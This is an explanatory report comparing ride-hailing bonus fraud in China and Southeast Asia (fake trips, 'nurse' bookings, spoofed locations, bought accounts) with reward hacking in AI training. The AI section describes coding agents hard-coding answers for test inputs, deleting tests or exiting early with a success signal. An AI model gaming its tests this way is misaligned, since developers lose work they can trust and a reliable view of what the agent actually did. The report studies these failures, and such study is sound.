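# What ride-hailing fraud teaches about designing rewards for AI agents

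## How ride-hailing pay works and what it means to game a reward

Ride-hailing companies run phone apps that match people who want a ride with drivers nearby. Uber is the best known, Didi is the largest in China, and Grab and Gojek compete in Southeast Asia. These companies, which this report calls platforms, set the fare, keep a share of it and pay the driver by formula, often with bonuses for driving at certain times or for driving a lot. Many drivers and riders have learned to collect that money without providing or taking the rides the platform wanted to buy. People who train AI systems have a related problem, because they also score behaviour automatically and some of their systems learn to score well without doing the work. Platforms have had more than a decade to try remedies, and this report compares the two problems to learn from how those remedies fared.

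### One trip, from request to payment

A rider opens the app, types in a destination and sees a price for each kind of car. According to Uber's *Best Practices*, a guide for programmers who want to order rides from their own apps, a request includes the latitude and longitude of the pickup and dropoff and a code for the type of ride, and a quoted fare is held for two minutes. Software then looks for a driver based on how close each one is, the traffic, the destination and, in some markets, whether the driver and rider have complained about each other before. Once a driver accepts and arrives, the two check each other's names and the destination, as Uber's short guide for riders describes, and the driver starts the ride in the app. After the ride, they can rate each other from one to five.

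The company's computers record each ride as a short series of states: matching, accepted, arriving, in progress and completed, with others for a cancellation by either side. Uber defines the completed state as "The ride request has been completed by the driver," and the platform learns this from the driver.

In some cities, drivers earn a base fare plus an amount for each minute and mile, according to Uber's driver privacy notice, updated in August 2026. In others, software calculates an upfront fare from expected conditions, demand and similar trips, and the driver sees it before accepting. Either way, Uber subtracts a service fee. The Kenyan version of Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* puts the fee at 25 percent of what riders pay.

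Nobody from the company is in the car, so almost everything in that calculation comes from a phone. The company knows which account requested the ride, but not whether a person got in. It knows somewhat more about who is driving, because Uber occasionally asks drivers for a live selfie before they go online and may compare it with the profile photo. It gets the car's location from the driver's phone, which the app tracks even when running in the background, and the trip's start and end times from what the driver does in the app. Uber also collects motion data, which could help show whether a phone travelled, but that data comes from the same phone.

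The best independent check is the rider, who will usually complain if charged for a trip that never happened. But this only works if the rider and the driver are different people with different interests. If they are friends, or if one person is holding both phones, their reports will match even if no trip took place. This is called collusion, in which two or more parties act together to collect a payment that none of them could collect alone.

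### Payments on top of the fare

A fare pays for a ride someone has already requested. It does less to get drivers to start work at five in the morning or to persuade new riders to try the app. Platforms therefore also use incentives, which are payments on top of the fare or discounts for riders, intended to change behaviour.

The simplest scheme is a bonus on each trip. Boost+, described in Uber's *Driver Promotions*, pays extra for completed trips that begin in a marked area during a set period. Uber's *Introducing trips in a row* (2024) describes another scheme, in which drivers get an extra 5 percent for each trip they accept in succession, up to 20 percent, and drop a level after declining or cancelling one.

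Other bonuses depend on completing a set number of trips. Uber calls its version Quest and gives the example of an extra $100 for completing 30 trips over three days. A driver who stops at 29 gets none of the bonus, so the 30th trip is worth its fare plus $100, however short it is.

Platforms also pay to attract new riders and drivers. A new rider may get a voucher or discount on the first ride. An existing user who recruits a driver gets a referral payment, but only after the recruit has finished a set number of trips. Under Uber's published referral rules, cancelled trips do not count towards that number. The same rules give a fairly good idea of how the payments can be exploited, because they forbid people to request themselves as a rider, arrange trips with riders in advance, have someone else drive for them or open duplicate accounts.

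Cancellation fees compensate a driver for a trip that did not take place. If the rider cancels more than two minutes after the driver accepts, the driver gets either a standard fee or pay for the time and distance already driven towards the pickup, whichever is more, according to Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained*. A rider who doesn't show up may also owe a fee if the driver cancels after waiting at least seven minutes for an ordinary UberX trip or fifteen for Uber Black, according to Uber's *Am I charged for canceling?*.

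Finally, surge raises fares or pay when an area has more requests than available drivers. The driver's map shows surge areas in yellow, orange and red. Higher prices should draw more drivers to the area, and prices should then return to normal. But the platform can only count drivers whose apps are on, and drivers choose when to turn them on or off.

Most of these payments depend on the same event, a completed trip in the log. A single entry can earn a fare, a per-trip bonus and a surge supplement while also counting towards a Quest and someone's referral payment. One false entry, such as a fake trip between two phones on the same table, can therefore trigger several payments.

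### Proxy, gaming and fraud

A ride-hailing platform wants passengers taken where they are going, but it measures and pays for completed trips. The completed trip is a useful proxy because it usually means a passenger got where they were going. Gaming means raising the measured quantity without delivering what it stands for, whether or not that breaks a rule. Fraud is gaming that relies on false information, such as an invented rider or location.

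Some sources define fraud more broadly. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (Hewageegana, Harischandra and colleagues, 2025) includes long-hauling, along with false locations and rides that a driver and passenger invent together. Long-hauling means taking a needlessly long route to increase a fare that depends on time and distance. The passenger overpays, but every mile in the log may be real, so under the narrower definition it is gaming and not necessarily fraud. Uber's *ACTS CONSTITUTING FRAUD* lists fake accounts and GPS tampering, but also causing users to cancel, which a driver could do by dawdling until the rider gives up.

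I would not insist on the vocabulary if it made no practical difference, but it does.

Fraud involves a false record, which the platform might find with better checking. When a driver takes a long detour or approaches the kerb slowly, the trip record is still accurate, so the platform has to change what it pays for or try to judge what the driver intended.

Goodhart's law is about why proxies fail. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

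Drivers can game Quest without lying. For years, each trip counted equally towards the goal, whatever its length. In *Uber Quests Are Changing*, an article on The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, a driver with seven years on the apps described the obvious response, which was to finish the Quest quickly by taking short and medium trips. One offer in the article was $195 for 80 trips, or about $2.44 a trip for a driver who reaches the goal. That adds almost half to a $5 fare but only 8 percent to a $30 one. The number of trips had been a reasonable measure of how much driving someone had done, but it became partly a measure of how well they had avoided long trips.

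Uber has since switched its Quest goals to dollars earned, as Giles (2024) announced for the company in *Quest Goals*. The post's example was $60 for earning $875, or about 7 cents per dollar of fare on short and long trips alike. Giles says the change was meant to keep drivers' earnings "top of mind" and does not mention short trips. The driver suspected that Uber wanted to pay smaller bonuses and to get people to accept longer, more expensive trips, though one comparison can't show whether bonuses shrank, because offers vary by driver and by week. The same article already advised going after high-surge trips at rush hour to meet the new target.

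### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries something, a program turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the system so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. After many rounds, the robot may put mugs away reliably, though nobody has told it how to move its arm.

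Developers now train coding agents in much the same way. A coding agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers choose a bug that someone has already fixed in a public software project, restore the code from before the fix, and give the agent a description of the bug. They withhold a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, then run those tests on whatever the agent produces. If the tests pass, the agent gets its reward. Because no person has to read the code, developers can do this at enormous scale.

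Suppose an online shop charges the wrong postage on parcels over 20 kilograms, and the tests use parcels of 21, 25 and 30 kilograms. An agent could fix this honestly by correcting the rule. But if it has seen or guessed the tests, it could instead add three lines of code that return the expected postage for exactly those weights. Every test would then pass, but a customer with a 22-kilogram parcel would still pay the wrong price.

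The reward is the same in both cases, so training reinforces the trick just as it would a real solution. If the trick is also easier to find, it will appear in more of the agent's attempts and get more reinforcement. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system games the reward or test that developers use to train or judge it. Other known methods include deleting the tests and making the program exit early with a success signal.

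A little notation shows what the postage trick has in common with a fake trip. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^{*}$ for what the designer really wants and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy reward. The gap between them, for a situation $x$ and a response $y$, is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a real trip or a real repair gets 1 on both measures, and the gap is zero. For an invented trip or the three-line trick, the proxy is still 1 but the true value is 0, so the gap is −1. The formula for pay contains only $\tilde{r}$, so it gives the same result in both cases. A few accidental cases with a gap may do little harm. The trouble starts when training, or a driver looking for extra income, searches for high values of $\tilde{r}$ and the cases with a gap are the easiest to produce.

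Tests can also be wrong without anyone exploiting them. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen AI models, distinguishes two errors, passing an incorrect solution and failing a correct one. The second error teaches the model to avoid something it did right. Reward hacking is a special case of the first, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness in the test rather than passing a badly written one by luck. A ride-hailing platform can make the same two errors when a faulty GPS signal leads it to credit a trip that did not happen or makes a real one look fake.

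Dharna and colleagues instead divide reward hacking by what is broken. In the first kind, the reward itself is at fault, and the designer has to change what earns it. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment lets the agent bypass the task, and the designer has to fix the environment. The old Quest belongs to the first kind, since drivers followed the rule as written and the rule favoured short trips. A false GPS signal is closer to the second. Dharna and colleagues admit that the division is fuzzy. A fake trip made to reach a Quest goal, for example, fits partly in both.

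### What the two have in common, and one difference

In both settings, a designer gives out rewards automatically and at scale, based on a signal that the recipient can influence. Putting an inspector in every car would stop most invented trips, but it would cost more than most fares. An expert could read every piece of code an agent writes, but the Qwen Team objects that expert review cannot scale, however faithful it may be to what people want. A crude signal would be much safer to use if drivers had no control over the phone and agents had no access to the tests and the files around them. But drivers have to carry the phone with them, and agents need access to the code to repair it.

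The comparison between drivers and AI models is limited because rewards affect them differently. A driver chooses how to respond to pay, weighing the bonus against the fuel, the hours and the risk of losing the account, and may decide that a fake trip is wrong or not worth the bother. In training, the reward is a number that the software uses to alter the model itself, without the model first weighing an offer. The change makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

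## Fake trips for bonuses in China, 2015 to 2016

Drivers in China had this choice in 2015, and many chose the fake trip. Uber was trying to catch up with Didi, then called Didi Kuaidi, which had about 78 percent of Chinese ride bookings to Uber's 11 percent. According to *Uber's Alibaba-like approach in China* (Cendrowski, 2015), Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told investors in a leaked memo that the company was recording 1 million rides a day in China and investing $1.1 billion there that year. Much of the money probably went to free rides for passengers and bonuses for drivers.

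The bonuses changed daily. Some trips earned the driver a bonus of three times the fare, on top of the fare itself. Other bonuses depended on the number of trips. Quartz's *Fake drivers and passengers are boosting Uber’s growth in China* described one offer of 300 yuan, about $50, for every 30 trips.

### Two accounts or a nurse

One of the drivers was a security guard in Shanghai who used the alias James Li. His job paid 3,000 yuan a month. He made 8,000 yuan in a month by driving for Uber at weekends, partly from trips that nobody took. *One driver explains how he's helping rip off Uber* (2015), the Macau Daily Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes his case and two ways to fake a trip.

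A driver could fake trips alone with a modified phone that handled several phone numbers, and therefore several Uber accounts. He requested a ride from one account and accepted it from another. If he had a real passenger waiting at the airport and didn't want to drive there for nothing, he could book himself a ride there. Uber's GPS record would show a real journey, although the passenger was fake. Some people did this on a larger scale. Greive (2019), in *The extraordinary and appalling true story of the rise of Uber*, mentions cars with stacks of iPhones in the front to simulate drivers and more in the back to simulate passengers.

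A driver without a modified phone could hire someone in an invitation-only online forum to book a fake trip. In the forum's slang, the driver was the "patient", the person who booked the trip was the "nurse", and the booking was the "injection". The nurse used special software to place a request close to the patient's car, so that Uber would match the two. The patient drove the route without a passenger while the nurse watched from a distance, confirmed the trip and paid Uber. The patient then repaid the nurse the fare plus a fee, usually about $1.60, or 10 yuan.

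Nurses also sought out patients. Wang Xiangyu started driving for Uber in late June 2015, and his first order came from a nurse who asked whether he wanted an injection, according to China Daily's *Phantom rides leave Uber drivers in a quandary* (2015). He accepted, and he also got a real order from Didi. He drove the Didi passenger to the destination and collected bonuses from both companies for the same drive.

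China Internet Watch's *Over 200k Taobao fraud transaction accounts targeting Uber*, an English version of a Chinese press investigation, describes two kinds of teams of nurses. In one kind, four people with many accounts each rode in the car and took turns getting in and out over short distances. The other kind never went near the car and simulated the drive with false locations. Drivers in Southeast Asia later used this method widely.

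### Accounts and phones for sale

Drivers could buy most of what they needed to fake trips from shops on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. China Daily found more than 300 shops there selling Uber accounts and modified devices. A rider account cost 15 yuan, and a phone that could generate accounts by itself cost 2,000 yuan. Bloomberg found a modified iPhone 5C for 2,500 yuan that could show Uber's software a different 15-digit identity number each time, so one phone looked like many. Driver accounts, which let people skip Uber's checks on licences and criminal records, started at 7 yuan.

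One salesman said that his shop had sold more than 15,000 accounts in a month. He had driven for Uber and now earned 20,000 yuan a month, twice as much as before. Some customers bought 100 or even 500 accounts at a time. The shops that China Internet Watch describes gave buyers a free handbook, and a sales clerk warned them never to use the same rider account twice with the same driver. A new driver could therefore buy both the equipment and some of the experience of people Uber had already caught.

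### What a fake trip paid

Let $F$ be the fare, $c$ the share of it that the company keeps as commission, $B$ the bonus and $n$ the nurse's fee. The nurse, acting as the rider, pays $F$ to Uber. Uber pays the driver $(1-c)F$ plus $B$, and the driver gives the nurse $F+n$. The driver's profit is

$$(1-c)F + B - F - n = B - cF - n.$$

The fare ends up back where it started, minus the commission. Ignoring penalties, a fake trip is therefore profitable whenever the bonus exceeds the commission plus the nurse's fee. The formula leaves out petrol and time, but a driver who had to go to the airport anyway uses no extra petrol or time.

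A driver surnamed Zhang told the technology site Motherboard in 2016 that Didi drivers kept only 70 percent of the fare, so $c$ can be 0.3. Uber's commission may have been lower, since its bonus-paying service in China was technically a nonprofit, but that would make faking more profitable. On a 30-yuan fare, the commission is 9 yuan and the nurse costs 10, so the trip costs 19 yuan to stage. A bonus of three times the fare brings in 90 yuan and leaves a profit of 71 yuan, compared with the roughly 100 yuan a day that James Li's job as a guard paid.

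Without a nurse the profit would be 81 yuan, and a 2,500-yuan phone would pay for itself after 31 trips.

Bonuses for reaching a total work differently, because it can be profitable to fake only the last few trips. If the bonus were 300 yuan for 30 trips, and each trip with a 10-yuan fare cost 13 yuan to stage through a nurse, faking all 30 would cost 390 yuan and lose money. But a driver who had completed 27 real trips could fake the last three for 39 yuan and collect the full 300. Two drivers in the Chinese press investigation gave a similar reason for occasionally faking trips. Their target was 85 orders a week, which they said meant working 12 hours a day, six days a week.

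Free-ride vouchers made faking easier still. When a passenger rides on free credit, Uber itself pays the driver, as International Business Times' *Uber taken for a ride by scammer drivers* points out. The fare no longer has to come out of the faker's pocket. If the voucher is worth $V$, the profit becomes

$$B - cF - n + \min(V,F),$$

where the last term is the smaller of the voucher and the fare, because a 50-yuan voucher saves only 30 yuan on a 30-yuan ride.

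A driver could profit from a fake trip without a bonus if the nurse used a coupon that Uber gave new riders. Wang's nurse offered him a trip worth 50 yuan, the value of the coupon, and wanted 25 yuan in return. If Uber kept 30 percent of the fare, he would make 10 yuan with no bonus and 40 yuan with a 30-yuan bonus. The nurse charged more than the usual 10 yuan because she also supplied the coupon.

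| Fake trip, amounts in yuan | Fare | Bonus | Voucher | Nurse's fee | Driver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of three times the fare | 30 | 90 | none | 10 | 71 |
| Flat bonus of 50 | 30 | 50 | none | 10 | 31 |
| Flat bonus of 30 | 30 | 30 | none | 10 | 11 |
| Voucher and a bonus of 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Voucher and no bonus | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 10 |

An unused rider account came with a new-rider voucher from Uber worth 30 yuan, according to China Internet Watch. China Daily found these accounts selling for 15 yuan, half the voucher's value.

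With a flat bonus, or none, the best fare to fake is exactly the value of the voucher. A lower fare wastes part of the voucher, and with a higher one the faker pays the difference and gets only 70 percent of it back. Didi's records of one case fit this well. Huang (2016) reported that a Beijing court had sentenced a taxi driver's wife to eight months in prison for collecting more than 14,000 yuan in Didi vouchers between February and June 2015, using five drivers' accounts and rider accounts that she had bought. Didi had noticed a group of orders that all used vouchers, with fares equal to the voucher or slightly above it. It then found that the riders shared an internet address and a phone serial number, and that the routes were invented.

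### How many trips were fake

Nobody outside Uber could count the fake trips, and the company's statements were vague at first. In June 2015 a spokeswoman told Quartz that fraudulent drivers were a "tiny fraction" of the total. At the end of that month Uber told Bloomberg that fraud made up less than 10 percent of its bookings in China, and that it expected to get below 0.5 percent "in short order". In July several media reports put the share at 30 to 40 percent. Uber replied that its detection system showed about 3 percent, and set itself a two-month deadline to reach 0.5 percent.

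Uber's two percentages are compatible, since 3 is less than 10. But the 3 percent figure covers only trips that Uber's detection system flagged as fake, so the true share was higher unless the system also flagged many real trips by mistake.

The trade in rider accounts suggests that the press estimates are too high. China Internet Watch estimated that Taobao shops had sold more than 200,000 accounts for faking trips, and it assumed five fake trips per account, which gives a total of about 1 million. Uber was recording nearly 1 million trips every day, so if buyers used up those accounts in a month, fakes would make up roughly 3 percent of bookings. To reach 30 percent, fakers would have needed 300,000 trips a day and, at five trips per account, 1.8 million new accounts a month. Private sales and phones that generated their own accounts could have supplied some of these, but 1.8 million is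 still nine times the number of accounts in the estimate.

One driver's experience was much worse than these averages. Liu Quanfeng, a former construction worker, told China Daily that Uber had sent him 31 bookings in a week but he had picked up only 11 passengers. He blamed fakers for the cancellations. He may have been right, but a cancelled booking is not a completed trip, so his figures are little help in estimating the share of completed trips that were fake.

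The cost is also uncertain. China Daily calculated that 3 percent of daily bookings meant 30,000 fake orders, and that even with a 30-yuan bonus Uber's losses could exceed 2.7 million yuan a day. But 30,000 bonuses of 30 yuan come to only 900,000 yuan, or about $145,000. A loss of 2.7 million would require 90 yuan per fake trip. Even adding a full 50-yuan voucher to each trip would bring the total to only 2.4 million. Perhaps the newspaper assumed a bonus of three times a 30-yuan fare, but it doesn't explain the figure.

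The smaller sum would come to about $53 million over a year, or 5 percent of what Uber planned to invest in China. If 30 to 40 percent of trips had been fake, paying the same 30-yuan bonus on each would have used up half to two-thirds of that budget. This is another reason to doubt the highest estimates, but it doesn't disprove them.

### Why Uber might not want to find every fake

In June 2015 Kalanick was in China raising money, and he told investors in a letter that Uber's trips there had reached almost 1 million a day. Zhang Xu, an analyst at the research firm Analysys International, said at the time that the number was "definitely exaggerated". Each fake trip cost Uber a bonus but added to the count, so better detection would have saved the company money but made its growth look slower.

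Investors had much the same problem with Uber that Uber had with its drivers. They wanted a business with real passengers, but they judged it partly by a trip count that Uber supplied.

According to Huang, prosecutors in Beijing said that some companies knew professional fakers were taking their subsidies, and tolerated it because higher transaction figures helped them raise money. The prosecutors were talking about the wider industry of apps that sell local services. They named Uber as one of the places where faking was common, but did not say that Uber tolerated it. Uber also took a serious risk with Apple to fight fraud, which is good evidence that it wanted to stop at least some of it.

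### Bans, smaller bonuses and less predictable matching

Uber said that it permanently banned any driver or rider it caught faking trips. James Li knew of dozens of drivers who had lost their accounts in the past month, and was finding it harder to get what he called "safe shots". But a ban deters drivers less when they can easily come back, and a replacement driver account could cost as little as 7 yuan.

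Uber also cut the bonus for each trip from 50 yuan to 30. For the 30-yuan fare in the table, this reduced the profit from a fake trip from 31 yuan to 11. To remove the profit altogether, Uber would have had to cut the bonus to 19 yuan, and honest drivers would also have lost 31 yuan on every trip. Even then, a voucher could have made the fake trip profitable again.

Uber also changed what the bonus rewarded. It had been guaranteeing 6,000 yuan to drivers who took 85 orders in a week, and it replaced this with a doubled fare, which made a large number of very cheap trips less useful. If doubling means a bonus equal to the fare, the profit through a nurse is $(1-c)F-n$. A fake 10-yuan trip then loses 3 yuan, but a fake 30-yuan trip still makes 11. China Internet Watch reported that fakers soon began adjusting their fares to earn as much as possible within the new limit. Some honest drivers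 preferred the new rule. They expected to earn up to 5,000 yuan a week, less than before, but thought it was fairer to people who really drove.

The nurse scheme also depended on Uber sending each request to the nearest car. Uber therefore began choosing at random among drivers in a small area, so that a fake request could easily go to another driver. Fakers then advised drivers to go somewhere deserted, where Uber would have no other car to choose.

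This defence hurt honest drivers. When a nurse's order went to the wrong car, the nurse cancelled it, and drivers complained that they were receiving many more such orders. According to China Daily, Uber's rules took away drivers' subsidies if more than 55 percent of their bookings were cancelled. Twenty of Liu's 31 bookings, or about 65 percent, had not led to a trip. He was thinking of giving up the app.

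Didi made a similar change, moving from matching by distance towards matching by drivers' ratings. That made injections less reliable, but it also made each rating worth more. One Uber driver told Motherboard that a passenger got into the car and immediately started bargaining for a lower fare in exchange for a perfect review.

Taobao worked with Uber to close the shops. Big sellers often returned under another name, and some moved to the messaging service WeChat.

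Didi claimed to have "almost no false bookings" and attributed this partly to strong detection and partly to much lower driver incentives. The second explanation is plausible, since fakers preferred Uber because it paid the most, and switched to Didi when Didi's subsidies were higher. But Didi's incentives were not always low. In May 2015 a driver told the Chinese news site Huanqiu that Didi's new express service paid about 38 yuan on a 10-yuan fare, and that its rewards were higher than Uber's. The fraud was not negligible either. *恶意刷单套取补贴 专车司机因犯诈骗罪被判刑* (Shen, 2016) reported that Didi had gone to the police in Beijing and Shanghai in April and August 2015 about drivers whose accounts were repeatedly matched with the same riders. Courts later gave several people prison sentences of eight months to a year.

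### Uber's iPhone identification and Apple's objection

All of these schemes needed riders who looked new. Email addresses are free but phones cost money, so Uber started trying to recognise the phones in 2014, before most of the press reports about fake trips.

Gruber (2017) quotes Mike Isaac's account in the *New York Times*. Fraudsters in China were buying stolen, erased iPhones. Drivers used dozens of fake email addresses to open rider accounts on each phone, then requested rides and accepted them themselves. Uber's engineers added a little code that gave each iPhone a lasting identity, a practice known as fingerprinting.

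Gruber guessed that the app read an identifier from the phone and sent it to Uber. If somebody erased the phone and reinstalled the app, it would read the same identifier, and Uber would know that the "new" rider was using a phone it had seen before. Will Strafach examined a 2014 version of the app and found that it read the phone's serial number through functions that Apple did not allow outside developers to use.

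Apple's rules prohibited this. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, believed that erasing an iPhone should leave no trace of the owner's identity. That also protects people who buy used phones in good faith, who could otherwise inherit a fraudster's record. Uber knew that Apple would object, and Kalanick told employees to hide the code from Apple's engineers. Employees set the app to behave differently in Cupertino, where Apple has its headquarters. Apple found out, and Kalanick agreed to stop after Cook threatened to remove Uber from the App Store, which would have cut Uber off from millions of customers.

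When the story came out in 2017, many readers thought that Uber had followed people's movements after they deleted the app. The *Times* had first written that Uber was "tracking" iPhones, then changed this to "identifying and tagging" (Bracy, *NYTs silently corrects Uber story, but company still faces privacy outrage*). Gruber thought it unlikely that the code did anything while the app was not installed. Uber denied tracking anyone's location after deletion, but told reporters that it still used "similar techniques" to block suspicious logins (Lui, 2017, *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*).

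In 2015, Uber was still blocking phones by their 15-digit identity numbers, which increased demand for phones and software that could change the number.

### Ghost drivers

Uber's Chinese business merged with Didi on August 1, 2016, and drivers and passengers worried that the subsidies would end. The next month, passengers in at least six cities reported that "ghost drivers" had answered their ride requests. These drivers' profile photos showed distorted faces with pale skin and dark lips.

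These drivers were after small fees from real passengers. Sixth Tone's *‘Ghost Drivers’ Plague Uber China* describes two methods. Some passengers were so alarmed by the driver's photo that they cancelled, and owed the driver a few yuan. In other cases the driver accepted the request, reported that the passenger had got in, and ended the trip almost at once. The photos may also have helped the drivers get past the facial recognition that Uber had introduced in April, according to an Uber employee quoted in Li's *‘Ghost’ Uber drivers take real payments from Chinese users without providing rides*. The employee suspected that a gang was involved because the pictures were so alike.

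The gaming had moved from bonuses that Uber paid to fees that passengers paid, though nothing in these reports shows that former nurses or their patients were responsible. This should have made the gaming easier to catch, because passengers were now victims with a reason to complain. Uber banned the accounts that people reported, refunded the fees and collected evidence for the police, according to Sixth Tone and Farber (2016), in *Uber ‘Ghost Drivers’ in China Are Scamming and Scaring Customers*. But it still depended on passengers to report the fraud. Zhang Kun, a 24-year-old in Zhengzhou, lost 4.20 yuan to a ghost driver and decided that it was too little to bother reporting.

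## False locations and multiple accounts in Southeast Asia, 2018 to 2019

Many drivers in Southeast Asia faked only their location, whereas the nurses in China who simulated drives remotely faked both the passenger and the journey. A driver who fakes only a location can take work from other drivers even while carrying real passengers who pay real fares.

A false location is harder to check than an invented rider. Drivers in China who booked themselves a ride to the airport at least left a true record of the route. If the phone reports a false position, the platform uses it to decide which driver is nearest, whether the car has reached the pickup, how far it went and whether it reached the destination. Comparing the fare with the distance won't expose the trip, because both come from the same false readings. The platform needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reported location, such as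 what other software is on the phone, whose face is in front of it, or a complaint from someone who was there.

### Three kinds of fraud in Singapore

The New Straits Times reported that Grab described the three main forms of fraud it faced at a briefing in Singapore in May 2019. In one, some drivers faked their phones' locations to appear to be in a shopping mall when they were far away. Grab's software then gave them passengers ahead of the drivers who were actually waiting there. The passengers waited longer, but the delay looked much like one caused by traffic.

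Other drivers used several phones and accounts to reach bonus targets, and pretended to complete cash rides. A cash ride leaves no card payment to trace, and a driver can fake one without paying the fare.

In the third form, drivers used altered copies of Grab's app that let them cancel as many rides as they liked without penalty. They could wait for the trips they wanted while passengers whose rides they had cancelled looked for another car.

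Indonesian drivers call the unauthorised apps *tuyul*, after a creature in folklore that steals money for its owner, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022). A fake order is an *order fiktif*, shortened to *opik*. Wahyudi and Sumaryono (2020), in *Cheating Behavior (Fraud) Driver Ojek Online*, interviewed four motorcycle taxi drivers in the city of Yogyakarta and found that false locations, fake orders and the trade in accounts supported one another. Someone with 30 driver accounts can't ride 30 motorcycles, so they need false locations to make the phones appear to move.

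### Arrests in Indonesia

In early 2018, police in Jakarta arrested 12 people over fake orders that had cost Grab Rp 600 million, about $44,700, in three months. Ten were registered Grab drivers. According to The Jakarta Post's *12 people suspected of placing fake orders on ride-hailing app* (2018), they worked together in a restaurant and had an "office" nearby with 170 phones. A go-between collected phones from the drivers and took them to a student, who received Rp 100,000 for placing a fake order from each one.

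That fee is hard to reconcile with the loss. Rp 600 million over three months is about Rp 6.7 million a day, or Rp 39,000 per phone. Paying the student for every phone would have cost Rp 17 million a day, more than twice what the group was taking. Either most of the phones went unused on most days, or Grab lost more than it knew.

A group of eight in Central Java used 53 fake driver accounts and 213 phones to take at least Rp 6 billion from Grab, according to *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?* in the South China Morning Post.

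Gojek, then written Go-Jek, had similar cases. Police arrested four of its drivers in February 2019 and said that each had registered up to 30 fake accounts and could make Rp 10 million ($678) a day. The Jakarta Post reported in *Ride-hailing app drivers caught faking orders, earning Rp 10 million per day* (2019) that the four had been faking orders since December 2018.

Gojek's bonuses make this figure believable. Drivers collected points for trips, and The Jakarta Post's *Go-Jek prosecutes partners creating fake orders* (2019) gives the rates that police described that July: Rp 200,000 for 30 points on a motorcycle and Rp 400,000 for 21 points in a car. As with the fake trips in China, the faker gains the bonus $B$ and loses the commission $cF$ on each trip. With $k$ accounts that each need $m$ cash trips to earn the bonus, the daily profit, before equipment and helpers, is

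$$k(B - mcF).$$

Suppose each trip earns one point, the fare is Rp 10,000 and the commission is 20 percent. Thirty car accounts would then make Rp 10.7 million a day, very close to the police figure. Thirty motorcycle accounts would make only Rp 4.2 million. Each account can earn only one such bonus a day, whether it is used honestly or not, so the extra accounts make the scheme lucrative.

The July article was about eight more arrests, which police made at a coffee shop in South Tangerang, near Jakarta, after receiving information from local people. Police estimated that the operation took in about Rp 3 million a day.

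Arrests don't show how common cheating was. The Institute for Development of Economics and Finance (INDEF), a research institute in Jakarta, surveyed drivers in 2018, and 61 percent said they knew another driver who had committed fraud. Forty-two percent named Gojek as the company with the most fraud, and 28 percent named Grab. These answers measure reputation, and a company with more drivers will also have more cheats for people to hear about.

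Accounts of the same survey disagree on a more important number. The South China Morning Post reported that more than 80 percent of drivers *received* fake orders every week. *With billions of dollars at stake*, an article by the consultancy Momentum Works, says instead that more than 80 percent *admitted* manipulating orders, which would make most drivers culprits rather than victims. The newspaper's version is more plausible because it fits the survey's finding that one driver in three saw fake orders daily.

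### Grab's campaign against fake orders

Grab (2018) launched "Grab Lawan Opik!", meaning "Grab Fights Fake Orders", on January 31, 2018, and planned to extend it to all 111 Indonesian cities where it operated. The campaign combined several measures that made different parts of cheating harder.

Grab offered a reward to the first person to report a fraud that Grab could prove. This made it riskier to cheat in groups, because any helper or honest driver nearby could now earn money by informing. The tips also gave Grab evidence that didn't come from a cheat's phone. The reward program produced 9,000 tips in its first quarter and, according to the South China Morning Post, led to ten police raids.

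Grab also closed tens of thousands of accounts, as Coconuts' *Grab fires tens of thousands of drivers in Indonesia over fraudulent activities* reported. It usually warned drivers first but closed some accounts immediately. A warning does a cheat very little harm and may reveal which tool Grab has learned to detect. Replacing a closed account cost more than in China, but stalls in Jakarta's malls sold accounts for up to Rp 1 million, which the car bonuses in the example above would cover in three days. Foo Wui Ngiap, who ran Grab's anti-fraud team, acknowledged that bans had created a black market in which banned drivers bought other people's verified accounts.

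Selfie checks made a bought account less useful. Gojek later introduced them too, and *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’*, Mustika and Savirani's study based on interviews with Gojek drivers in Yogyakarta, describes one driver who was stuck with three accounts he couldn't use. Other drivers got round the checks, but they needed an arrangement with the account's former owner, which is a real burden, particularly for someone with 30 accounts.

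In August 2018, Grab updated its app to lock out drivers whose phones contained location-faking software until they deleted it (Akbar, *Grab Indonesia Launches `Anti Tuyul` Feature*). This made it harder to use tools Grab knew about, but drivers could look for others. A Gojek drivers' group on Telegram, with more than 28,000 members, circulated new versions of such apps, some of them free. Foo told Momentum Works that the fastest cheats had adapted to a new rule in three hours.

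Police referrals were the only measure whose effects a driver couldn't undo by opening a new account. Grab reserved them for the worst cases, and most arrests were of people working in groups. A driver who faked his location on one phone had much less to fear from a referral.

### Whether fraud fell

In June 2018, Grab (2018) announced an 80 percent reduction in fraud since 2017, but it did not explain how it had measured this, and no independent figure confirms the reduction. The closest it came to giving a baseline was an estimate that fraud could affect up to 20 percent of rides in Indonesia "if left unchecked", which is a guess about a platform without defences.

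If 20 percent was the actual rate in 2017, an 80 percent fall would have left 4 percent. In early 2019, the consultancy Spire estimated that a similar share of Grab's Indonesian orders, 5 percent, were fake, compared with about 30 percent of Gojek's. But Yap reported that Spire had questioned only 40 drivers and 280 users, and Gojek objected that such a sample couldn't represent its orders. Even a perfect survey in 2019 couldn't show that fraud had fallen without an earlier survey for comparison.

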